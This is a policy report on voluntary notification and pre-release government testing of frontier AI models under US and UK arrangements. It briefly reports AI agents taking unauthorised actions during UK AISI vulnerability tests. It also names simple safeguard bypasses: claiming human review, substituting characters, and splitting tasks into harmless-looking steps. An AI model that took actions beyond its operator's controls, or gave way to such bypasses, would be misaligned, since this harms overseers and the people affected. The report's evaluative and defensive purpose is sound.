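# Voluntary Notification of Governments About Frontier AI Risks: What Agencies Without Blocking Authority Can and Cannot Do

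## Notification, testing and approval: what each one means

AI companies often tell a government body what a new frontier model can do before they release it. Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The bodies notified are mostly cybersecurity agencies and government testing institutes, and most have no legal power to stop a release. They can run tests, give advice and warn others, but the company decides what to do.

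US developers began to promise such disclosures in 2023, in commitments to the White House. The subject drew far more attention in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. A model that finds software flaws helps both defenders and attackers, so a few weeks' warning can matter a good deal to the defenders. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which called for a voluntary framework giving the government early access to models of this kind.

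### One release, from silence to approval

Notification is any act by which a developer tells a government body about a model's capabilities, risks, release plans or incidents. It can be as short as a three-line email. A hypothetical case shows how it differs from the stronger arrangements, testing and approval.

Suppose a company plans to release a model on 1 June. In April, its staff find that the model can discover an unknown flaw in hospital patient-record software and write a working attack on it. If the company keeps this to itself, the government finds out on 1 June or later, along with everybody else.

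If a company tells the national cybersecurity agency on 10 May that it will release a new model on 1 June, and that the model is good at breaking into hospital software, the agency can start preparing. It can also ask questions, but the company is free to leave them unanswered.

A briefing is a notification in which the developer describes the model but the agency does not use it. For example, the company's engineers might report that the model completed 14 of 20 simulated break-ins and that its safeguards (measures that limit what users can get a model to do, such as refusal training and misuse detection) stopped 95 of 100 attempts at misuse. The numbers are useful, but the company chose the tests and wrote up the results. The agency cannot tell whether a more persistent attacker would have completed 18 of the 20 break-ins with the same model.

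Pre-deployment testing closes part of that gap, because an outside body examines the model before release. The agency gets two weeks with the model, perhaps including a copy with its safeguards switched off. It sets up 20 break-ins of its own design, and the model completes 17. On the copy with safeguards on, one tester gets past the refusals in an afternoon. The agency may now know something the company did not, but its legal position has not changed since 10 May.

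The agency can use the finding to give advice, but nobody has to comply. It might recommend that the company hold the model back until the software's maker has a patch ready. If its confidentiality terms with the company allow, it might also recommend that hospitals switch off the vulnerable feature. In a real example from 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten non-binding practices for incidents in which an AI agent, during training or evaluation, takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that breach its operator's controls. According to the National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices cover details such as network allowlists and drills, and all of them are voluntary.

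Under an approval regime, the company may not release the model on 1 June unless the agency has agreed. A company that thinks the agency is wrong has to persuade it or go to court. Approval is the most familiar form of blocking authority, the legal power to prevent, delay or reverse a model's release. A government can also have blocking authority without an approval step, by allowing releases by default and keeping the power to withdraw a model afterward.

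An agency with more power over a release does not necessarily know more about the product. The US Food and Drug Administration can keep a medicine off the market, but it judges the medicine largely on trials that the manufacturer ran. An AI testing institute with no veto may have spent weeks testing the model directly.

### The duty to tell and the power to stop

The words "voluntary" and "mandatory" conflate whether the developer must tell the government anything with whether the government can stop the release once it knows. These are separate questions, and all four combinations of answers exist.

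| | The recipient cannot stop the activity | The recipient can stop the activity |
|---|---|---|
| **Telling is voluntary** | Testing of frontier models by CAISI, a US government testing body | Most filings by foreign investors with CFIUS, the US committee that reviews such deals |
| **Telling is compulsory** | Reports by AI developers under US Executive Order 14110 (2023, rescinded 2025) | Applications to sell a new drug |

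The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), works by agreement with developers. It had carried out more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The announcement describes the agreements' effect on products as "voluntary product improvements", which accurately reflects the limits of CAISI's authority. Order 14110, by contrast, required developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, but it did not prevent them from releasing a model once they had reported.

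Most foreign investors in US businesses don't have to notify CFIUS, but many do so anyway because the president can order the parties to undo a deal that the committee never cleared, and clearance largely removes that risk. A veto can therefore lead companies to notify the government even when they have no duty to. CAISI can neither threaten AI developers with a comparable order nor offer them comparable protection.

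Some proposals fall between these categories. The American AI Security Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced on 10 November 2026, would require developers to give covered models to the National Security Agency (NSA) before release. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30 more, and deployment would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. If the government missed its deadline, however, the developer could release the model anyway, whereas a pure approval regime would keep it off the market until the agency approved it.

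Executive Order 14409 belongs with CAISI in the top left cell, at least on its wording. The text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for access that developers may grant, and states that its section on frontier models does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting. The order also has the NSA's director decide which models pass a classified threshold of cyber capability and so count as "covered frontier models". A developer can decline to give access, but it cannot opt out of that decision, as Breaking Defense (2026) pointed out, and may not even learn of the assessment. An agency's power to classify a model is separate from both a duty to notify and a power to block.

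The Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, warned in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the voluntary design could leave gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria for covered models are narrow, or if the review is too short to find the risks. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the Center for American Progress, argues that the arrangement is not really voluntary because the administration's conduct towards developers since June 2026 amounts to licensing. The think tank is a political opponent of the administration, though the events it relies on are on the public record. Its argument concerns pressure, while the table sorts regimes by legal power, and a government with little legal power can still put a lot of pressure on developers.

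### The agencies and whom they can command

Several of the agencies that receive notifications do have binding powers. Those powers mostly apply to somebody other than the AI developer.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates civilian cyber defence in the United States. It can issue binding operational directives, which can require federal civilian agencies to install a patch by a set date, for example. Order 14409 gave CISA 30 days to release directives and other guidance to speed up the defence of civilian federal systems. Such directives do not apply to private companies. In the invented case, CISA could order the Department of Veterans Affairs to patch the records software in its hospitals, but it could only urge a private hospital to do the same and the developer to wait.

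The NSA handles signals intelligence and protects national security systems, the networks that carry the government's classified, military and intelligence work. Its director can issue binding directives to the agencies that run those networks. Designating covered frontier models is a newer task, and the designation itself does not give the NSA power to block a model's release.

Of the three, CAISI deals most directly with developers but has the least formal power. It is part of NIST, a Commerce Department agency that develops standards and measurement methods and is not a regulator. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, but it cannot give orders to anyone. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that CAISI was allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British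 counterpart's budget, had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research.

CAISI changed in two further ways in autumn 2026. It was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) as agencies were adjusting to an executive order that tells them to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The law firm Arnold & Porter's commentary *What's In A Name?* (2026) finds that the order imposes no obligations on private parties. Most of the record uses the older name. The second change, a shift of authority towards the White House, may matter more. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior CAISI officials would answer to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, whom Lutnick had already invited to co-manage the centre. Critics who spoke to the Associated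 Press feared officials might alter or mute findings to suit the industry. Others thought closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and money.

The Bureau of Industry and Security, also in the Commerce Department, licenses exports, and its decisions bind AI developers. The Treasury mainly coordinates. Order 14409 puts it in charge of forming a clearinghouse, which companies join voluntarily, to find and confirm software flaws and get patches distributed.

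Outside the United States, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests frontier models by agreement with developers and, like CAISI, has no statutory power to demand a model or delay its release. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up its own institute. By contrast, the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, demand information from developers of general-purpose models and, in serious cases, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

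### Chronology, 2023 to 2026

- July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, one of which covers sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and other companies. Eight more companies joined in September 2023 and Apple in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether the companies kept their word.
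- 30 October 2023: President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, with its compulsory reports.
- August 2024: CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced its first testing agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI. It later renegotiated both to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*.
- 20 January 2025: President Trump rescinded order 14110. The 2023 commitments stayed in place, as Wang and colleagues note, so for frontier models the voluntary layer outlived the compulsory one.
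- April 2026: Anthropic announced Mythos.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.
- 2 June 2026: President Trump signed Executive Order 14409.
- 8 June 2026: Germany's National Security Council adopted the decision to found a German AI Security Institute, which LawAI, a legal research institute, traces to a commitment Germany made at the Seoul summit of 2024.
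- 12 June 2026: the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them.
- 26 June 2026: OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 as a limited preview at the government's request. A broad release followed in July.
- August 2026: the administration completed the voluntary framework that order 14409 had called for, but did not publish it. It was still unpublished when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared on 10 September. A month later Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, counted the range of models it covers among the things outsiders did not know.
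- 29 September 2026: leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on internal controls and audits.
- 4 October 2026: President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", as reported in CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). He put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of it.
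- 16 October 2026: NIST, the NSA and CISA published their ten practices for incidents. In them the agencies ask developers to meet existing legal duties to report cyber incidents to CISA, and to share information specific to AI with CAISI and the NSA voluntarily, a division that The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* lays out.
- 10 November 2026: the American AI Security Act went to committee in the House, so compulsory review before release remained a proposal.
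- 3 December 2026: officials met the Accord's signatories and agreed dates with them. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists an internal team and an external auditor for each company by 31 December, and a first review by an independent committee of each board by 31 January 2027. The 2023 commitments had no such timetable, although under this one each company hires its own auditor.

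## What developers undertake to tell governments, and when

A voluntary notification begins with decisions inside the company. In the hospital case, a tester watches the model write a working attack on patient-record software. Someone then has to compare the result with a threshold the company set in advance, and someone senior has to accept that the model has crossed it. After that, the company has to decide whether to tell a government and, if so, which part of it.

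Companies make mostly weak promises to governments in their frontier safety frameworks, the published policies on which capabilities trigger which precautions. Twelve companies had published a framework when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed them. Some of the firmer undertakings are in other documents.

### From test result to decision

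Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's experts draft a "risk report" and colleagues look for weaknesses in it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then make the final decision, and afterwards share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. At OpenAI, according to Stelling and colleagues, staff submit their results to an internal Safety Advisory Group, but the leadership can decide without the group's participation. In both companies, the executives who judge the seriousness of a finding are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

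A finding may never reach those executives as a threshold question, because the company may have no threshold for it. Anthropic's current ones cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by misaligned AI systems, and the automation of research. None is about hacking, so the hospital finding would not cross any of them. (Anthropic briefed officials on Mythos all the same.)

The company may also test too late, or fail to look for the relevant risk. Seven of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less for committing to a regular testing schedule. None scored above 10% for having a process to find kinds of risk not already on its list.

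Even a well-timed test can be inconclusive. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automated AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that it did not have to rely on the threshold alone. Comparing two models' capabilities is usually easier than judging whether one of them is dangerous, so a comparison of this kind might also be a good trigger for notifying a government.

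### The clauses compared

The table gives the closest equivalent to a notification clause from each of five developers. The entries for Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta come from the 2025 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored.

| Developer | Trigger | Recipient | Content | Operative words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | "policymakers" | The most concerning threat pathways, with policy recommendations | "will" |
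| OpenAI (2026) | One named model, Astra | "relevant government agencies" | The model itself, for testing | "will" |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | A critical capability level and a "material risk to overall public safety" | "appropriate government authorities" | Listed types of information | "aim to" |
| xAI (August 2025) | None; xAI chooses | "appropriate government agencies" | Unredacted versions of its publications | "may" |
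| Meta (2025) | Meta considers outside expertise relevant | External experts | Not specified | "where relevant" |

In the May 2025 version of its policy, as quoted by Stelling and colleagues, Anthropic committed to "notify a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2, the company's standard safeguards at the time. This was a good trigger by the standards of these documents, because Anthropic already had to decide which safeguards a model needed. The version in force since 8 July 2026 has no such clause. Anthropic's change log lists no removal in the four small updates of 2026, so the company probably removed the clause in February, when it rewrote the whole policy.

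The remaining promise is firmly worded but requires little. Anthropic commits to identifying the most concerning threat pathways, writing policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and sharing these with policymakers. It could keep that promise with a briefing paper for legislators that did not mention any particular model.

Anthropic makes much more detailed promises about what it will publish. It will issue a risk report every three to six months, plus a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Governments can read these only when everybody else can, and with the same redactions. The unredacted report goes to at least 200 employees, the board, the Trust and, in some cases, an outside reviewer, but the policy does not list any government agency as a recipient. Anthropic can still tell an agency more, though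 the policy does not require it to, and it has a testing agreement with CAISI. It covers legal reporting duties in separate documents.

OpenAI's commitments are spread across several documents. Stelling and colleagues found that the main one, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), mentions working with government and industry bodies without specifying what the company would share. In May 2026, OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026) to explain how its practices fit legal requirements in California and the European Union. In it, OpenAI says it will incorporate feedback from the US government, the European Commission and others "where appropriate" when it assesses risks. This commitment concerns information that governments give OpenAI, so it is not a notification clause.

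The promise in the table covers one model, Astra, which was approaching the framework's critical threshold for cyber capability. OpenAI wrote that it "will work with relevant government agencies" and with selected safety organisations to test Astra. "Will" is firm, but the company decides which agencies are relevant. The promise may not have remained OpenAI's position for long. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising the Preparedness Framework itself.

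Google DeepMind has a more general clause, which applies when a model meets two conditions. The model must reach a critical capability level, which Google DeepMind (2025) defines as a level that is dangerous "absent mitigation measures", and it must pose a material risk to public safety. A model could meet the first condition but not the second if Google judged its own safeguards to be good enough. An outside check would be especially useful then, because the company's opinion of its safeguards would be the only reason for not telling anyone. Even when a model meets both conditions, Google only aims to share the information, so it could try and fail to do so without breaking its commitment.

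xAI's "may" promises nothing, since a company is already free to give an agency its own documents. According to Stelling and colleagues, the framework of February 2025 had committed xAI to having outside testers examine its safeguards. By August only the option of sharing unredacted documents with such testers, or with agencies, was left. Meta's clause concerns experts who advise the company, which is consultation rather than notification.

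None of these clauses has a deadline, though the companies set deadlines elsewhere. Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed, and it sends a report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board. In November 2026 OpenAI published safety measures for each stage of a model's development. They include a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, according to *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞.

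A deadline also lets outsiders see when a company is late, which they cannot do with a promise to share information where appropriate. In 2024, for example, Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days later than its policy allowed.

### How two studies scored the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored each company's promises from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They read only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers, and gave firm commitments higher scores than discretionary ones. One researcher initially scored three of the four areas, and another scored governance, which includes information sharing. Two more then checked all the scores for consistency.

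For sharing information with other companies and governments, Anthropic and the Emirati company G42 scored 90%, Amazon 75%, Google DeepMind 50% and OpenAI 10%. The discussion of this criterion gives no scores for Meta or xAI. But seven of the twelve companies scored 25% or less, and four of the other five are named above, so at most one of Meta and xAI scored higher than 25%.

There is reason for some caution about the two top marks. SaferAI, where the researchers worked, had helped G42 write its framework. Anthropic earned its 90% partly by promising to notify the US government, a promise it has since dropped. OpenAI got a low mark even though its framework came second overall, with 33% to Anthropic's 34%, which shows that a company can describe its internal procedures thoroughly and still say little about what it would tell a government.

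Wang and colleagues scored what companies had visibly done to meet their 2023 commitments to the White House. The commitments signed in July covered only models more powerful than any then released, so a company behind the frontier might never have had a model that qualified. Those signed in September covered any model more powerful than the company's previous best.

The study split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in documents that the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Only OpenAI and Anthropic received credit for sharing information with government, because their 2024 agreements with CAISI gave it direct access to their models. Google, Microsoft and Meta did not, and xAI had not signed the commitments. All 16 companies belonged to a consortium that CAISI's parent agency had set up, but the researchers found no evidence that members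 used it to give the government non-public information, so membership did not count.

OpenAI did very badly in one study because its framework said little, but it passed the other because it had signed an agreement with a testing body. Google had made a middling promise, but there was no public evidence that it had acted on it. The testing agreements that Google DeepMind and Microsoft signed with CAISI in May 2026 would presumably earn both companies the point today.

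Neither method can detect a confidential briefing. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a company may not be free to reveal what it has told a government, so a fail means only that they found no public evidence. A pass is also limited evidence, because an agreement shows that a channel exists but not what has been sent through it. The scoring also required considerable judgement. Two researchers scored all 480 items separately and agreed on 363, about 76%, before discussing the rest. Companies also may not keep their commitments. Stelling and colleagues point out that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card after committing to share evaluation results. A high mark for a framework is therefore weak evidence that a company will tell an agency anything.

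### Promises made to the White House in 2026

Companies have also made promises directly to the government. In June 2026 OpenAI said it would comply with Executive Order 14409, as Dent (2026) reported in *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release*. This promise goes further on timing than the general clauses in the frameworks, because the review comes before release. But the scheme is voluntary, and OpenAI can withdraw its promise.

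The known steps of the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 include no duty to inform the government. The internal team, external auditor and board review due by the end of January 2027 are all ways for a company to check itself. The auditor may well learn things that an agency would want to know, but none of these steps requires anyone to pass them on.

### Two proposals for a better notification

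Researchers had suggested more systematic arrangements before most of these texts existed. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien et al., 2024) proposes adapting a practice from computer security, where someone who finds a software flaw tells the people who can fix it before telling the public. Under the proposal, a "finder", usually the developer, reports a dangerous capability in an AI model to a coordinator in or close to government. The coordinator decides which reports matter and passes them to "defenders", the agencies and companies that can respond to the danger. Reporting could be voluntary, compulsory or a mixture.

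A company that has found a flaw in hospital software may not know whether to call CISA, the health department or the software's maker. Under this scheme, it would call only the coordinator. The clearinghouse that order 14409 assigns to the Treasury does part of this job, but it handles software flaws, not reports that a model has become good at finding them. Defenders would want both kinds of report. The drawback is that the coordinator would hold a collection of descriptions of dangerous capabilities, which would be a target for theft.

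*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt et al., 2024) proposes a broader arrangement, in which developers regularly report safety-critical information to government, industry and civil society, because developers have much of this information and others need it. Other companies could then manage their risks better, and policymakers could write more precise rules. The previous proposal is better suited to an emergency, but regular reports would give an agency the background to judge how unusual an urgent report is. Without that background, it would have to take the developer's word.

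Both proposals depend on the report being good enough to act on, not on the recipient being able to block a release. The clauses in the frameworks do little to ensure that reports are good enough. The invented notification below, which the company sends on 10 May, applies both proposals to the hospital case.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Capability | The model found an unknown flaw in a widely used patient-record program and wrote a working attack on it. It also completes most simulated break-ins without human help. |
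| Evidence | 14 of 20 simulated break-ins completed, in tests that company engineers designed and ran. A second engineer repeated the hospital attack on a clean installation. Logs available on request. |
| Confidence | High that the flaw is real. Low that 14 is the most the model can do, because the engineers spent only three days on the tests. |
| Safeguards | Stopped 95 of 100 attempts at misuse. In four of the five failures the tester split the task into harmless-looking steps. Nobody outside the company has tried. |
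| Release plan | General release on 1 June. The company can still change the date or limit access until 25 May. |
| Action requested | Put us in touch with the program's maker by 13 May. Tell us by 20 May if a patch will take longer than the release date allows. Do not share the attack code beyond the maker and CISA. |

The first two fields are separate because a company can describe a capability accurately on weak evidence, or conclude too much from solid test results. An agency that has the test design can immediately see that the company itself chose all 20 break-ins.

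Developers would probably most like to leave out the confidence field, because they have to admit in it what they don't know. It is also very useful to the agency. Officials who had read "low confidence" on 10 May would have been less surprised when their own tests produced 17 break-ins, and could have planned from the start for a model more capable than the headline figure suggested.

In the safeguards entry, the figure of 95 out of 100 is likewise less reassuring than it looks, because four of the five failures used the same trick, which an attacker could repeat at will.

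A release date is of limited use to an agency unless the company also says when it can no longer change its plans. Here the agency has 15 days in which its advice could affect the release, and another week to warn hospitals. If the company notified it on 26 May, the agency would learn the same facts about the model but have time only to warn hospitals.

The last field turns the disclosure into a request by naming a task for the agency and a date. Without it, an agency that receives 20 pages of test results has to work out what the company wants, and may reasonably conclude that the company only wants to be able to say it told someone. A specific request is harder to ignore. It also commits the company a little, because a developer that asks whether the patch will be ready has more or less admitted that the answer matters to its release.

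## From briefing to hands-on testing: how agencies get access

Even a notification as candid as the one of 10 May leaves the agency dependent on the company's own account. The company offered its logs, but they cover only the tests someone ran. If no engineer tried to attack a hospital's backup servers, the logs contain nothing about backups, and if the agency asks about them, the company can honestly say only that it doesn't know.

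An agency with access to the model can run that test itself, along with tests that the company could not run. The NSA presumably knows attack methods that it cannot describe to engineers who lack security clearances, but its own staff can check whether a model reproduces them. An agency that has put several companies' models through the same 20 break-ins can also tell whether 17 successes is exceptional, whereas each company has only its own unreleased models to compare.

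How much an agency learns depends on which version of the model it gets. A tester who uses the public version learns mostly what the safeguards stop. If the model refuses to attack the records software, the tester still doesn't know whether it could, which matters because an attacker may find a way past the refusals or steal the model. A version without safeguards shows whether the model can carry out the attack, but not how well the released version will resist misuse, so the agency needs both. It also needs something close to the final model. If the company lends out a version in April and keeps training until late May, the released model will differ from the one the agency tested.

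### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI signed its first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, when it was still the US AI Safety Institute. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* describes access to each company's major new models before and after public release, along with joint research on how to evaluate and reduce risks. The institute also planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to the two companies.

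The agreements were memoranda of understanding, which *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes as not legally binding. Either company could presumably have withheld a model without legal consequences. The announcement did not mention a minimum testing period before release or specify which new models count as "major". The Congressional Research Service adds that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include all frontier developers.

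The Trump administration later renegotiated both agreements to fit the AI Action Plan, its national AI strategy, and the Commerce Secretary's instructions to CAISI. NIST did not list the changed clauses when it announced this in May 2026, but the emphasis had clearly shifted from safety research, the subject of the 2024 announcement, to national security and the government's understanding of international competition in AI. The 2026 announcement also does not mention the British institute.

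The same announcement added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) concluded that every major US frontier developer was now taking part, although that count leaves out Meta.

According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can measure dangerous abilities directly. Specialists from other agencies may take part in the testing and give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, where a government weapons expert could, for example, compare a model's answers with secret information that the developer's staff are not allowed to see.

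Some of CAISI's 40-odd evaluations were of advanced models that had not yet been released. NIST gives only a total, so outsiders cannot tell how many evaluations took place before release. The total also does not show how thorough the tests were or how often a developer changed something as a result. SecureWorld argues that CAISI's credibility will depend much more on whether its assessments change what companies release than on how many models it has evaluated.

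In at least one recorded case, testing with an agency led a developer to make changes. Anthropic's work with CAISI showed that users could get past some of its safeguards by claiming that human review had taken place or by substituting characters in the text, and SecureWorld reports that Anthropic then fixed these weaknesses. Neither trick takes much expertise, which suggests that even a developer with a large safety staff can overlook simple problems.

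This is also an easy case for voluntary testing. Such patches usually take little work, and Anthropic had its own reasons to want one. A developer that accepts a patch might still ignore advice to delay a release by a month.

### What UK AISI gets, and what it publishes

UK AISI also works by agreement, and it routinely tests advanced models before release. It is the best-funded government-backed AI body in the world, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

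UK AISI makes some of its findings public. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian-language account of reporting by the US news outlet Politico, cites results that the institute announced on 4 August 2026. In 122 runs in which AI agents looked for software vulnerabilities, the institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions by the agents. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of them.

Besides recording whether the agents found the vulnerabilities, which would have been enough to test their ability, UK AISI recorded what else they did. A hospital would want to know this before running such an agent on its network. The figures do not show that Mythos 5 is much worse than other models, because Kommersant does not report how many of the 122 runs used it. If nearly all of them did, 17 out of 19 is unremarkable.

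UK AISI published the results almost two months after the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos, so they came too late to inform the public debate about the original release. The institute may have shared them with Anthropic privately before then.

Voluntary access can also stop at short notice. In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but had not received Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's explanation, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, was that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model twice within a month.

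The White House also influenced who got access first. Its Office of the National Cyber Director had asked both developers to let the US government test their new models before the British did. By 11 October the administration had reversed that request, according to the Telegraph report relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). UK AISI had to wait because it never had a legal right to access the models.

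### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, step by step

The CAISI agreements cover any national security risk the parties choose to test for. The procedure in section 3 of the June 2026 order covers only hacking ability and is led by other agencies. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gives the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design it and requires them to consult NIST. But the NSA's director does not have to consult NIST when deciding what counts as a covered frontier model, and the order does not mention CAISI, so the government's most experienced tester of unreleased models has no guaranteed part in that decision.

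The invented dates below show how the hospital case might have gone if the company had used this procedure instead of waiting until 10 May.

| Date | Step under section 3 | What the company could do instead |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | The company asks whether its model counts as a covered frontier model | Not ask |
| 15 April | The NSA's director decides that it does | Nothing, since the director does not need its consent |
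| 18 April | The company gives the government access | Refuse, or give access for only five days |
| 4 May | The company and the government agree on trusted partners | Choose its own partners, or have none |
| 18 May | The trusted partners get the model | Pick another date |
| 1 June | General release | Pick another date |

The decision of 15 April rests on a threshold score and a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how good a model is at hacking. The obvious reason for secrecy is that attackers could use detailed tests of offensive ability to evaluate or improve their own systems, as Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* points out.

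The drawback is that developers may not know in advance whether a model will pass the threshold. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes this in its analysis of the order and adds that the criteria do not go through the public consultation that usually accompanies federal standards. The order lets the agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might learn its model's score but cannot demand it.

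The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The order is ambiguous on this point. The sentence giving the director the decision directly follows one about determining the threshold, so it could refer to the threshold, individual models or both. On the Federation's reading, nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the standing to catch a mistake.

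The Federation's remedy is to bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and work under contract to the Defense Department. Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation concedes that adding an assessor would take time and resources, and time is already short because the procedure allows at most 30 days of access.

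Those days end when the trusted partners get the model, which in the table is two weeks before general release. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that gave the government five days would still be following the procedure. The order has no step for what happens if the tests go badly, so the company could give its partners the model on 18 May even if it had alarmed every tester.

A draft from May would have allowed up to 90 days. The White House invited AI executives to a signing ceremony, then cancelled it after Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks lobbied against the draft overnight (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). President Trump said he did not want a regulatory "blocker" while the United States was ahead of China. The draft already ruled out licensing, and Lennett calls it nearly identical to the signed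 order, so the shorter window is the clearest concession to the objectors.

In the hospital case, 90 days of access would have begun on 17 February instead of 18 April. The extra 60 days might have been less useful to the agency than they seem, because the company may not have had a finished model in February, and an early version could have given misleading results. To offer 90 days with the final version, the company would have had to hold back a finished product for three months, which hardly any developer would volunteer to do.

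The trusted partners are organisations that get the model early to improve the security of critical infrastructure. The company and the government choose them together. The order contains no criteria for the choice, and the Federation wants NIST to publish some. Ropes & Gray notes that early access could also be a commercial advantage. If one hospital software firm gets the model on 18 May and its competitor gets it on 1 June, the first has two extra weeks to find and fix flaws in its products.

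The clause against mandatory licensing applies only to what agencies do under section 3. Another part of the order preserves agencies' existing legal powers, and under a further clause, the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court. A developer could not use the licensing clause to fight an export restriction, for example, because the restriction would rest on a different law.

### How the rules protect trade secrets

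A developer that gives testers access to a model takes a commercial risk. The testers may infer from the model's behaviour how the company trained it, and the release date would be useful to a competitor. The Congressional Research Service expects participating companies to face more probing questions about a model's architecture, its training data and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

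The order makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but does not define "appropriate". In the hospital case, a nondisclosure term could prevent the agency from passing on the test results. A restriction on use could limit staff to evaluating the model, which is reasonable for the NSA because it carries out its own hacking operations. A term on insider risk could require the agency to vet everyone who handles the model and log their use of it. Ropes & Gray advised developers in June to examine such terms carefully before joining, because the details were still open to negotiation.

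Federal law gives a company's secrets some protection whatever the parties agree. The Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for a federal employee to disclose a company's trade secrets without legal authority, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of the job. The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request government records but exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information, so a competitor can't obtain a company's secrets by requesting test results from CAISI.

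These laws protect much less against theft, and the Congressional Research Service names the concentration of sensitive model details in federal systems as a risk of the order. Ropes & Gray also points out that if a developer is based outside the United States, its own government might object to it giving a model to an American signals intelligence agency.

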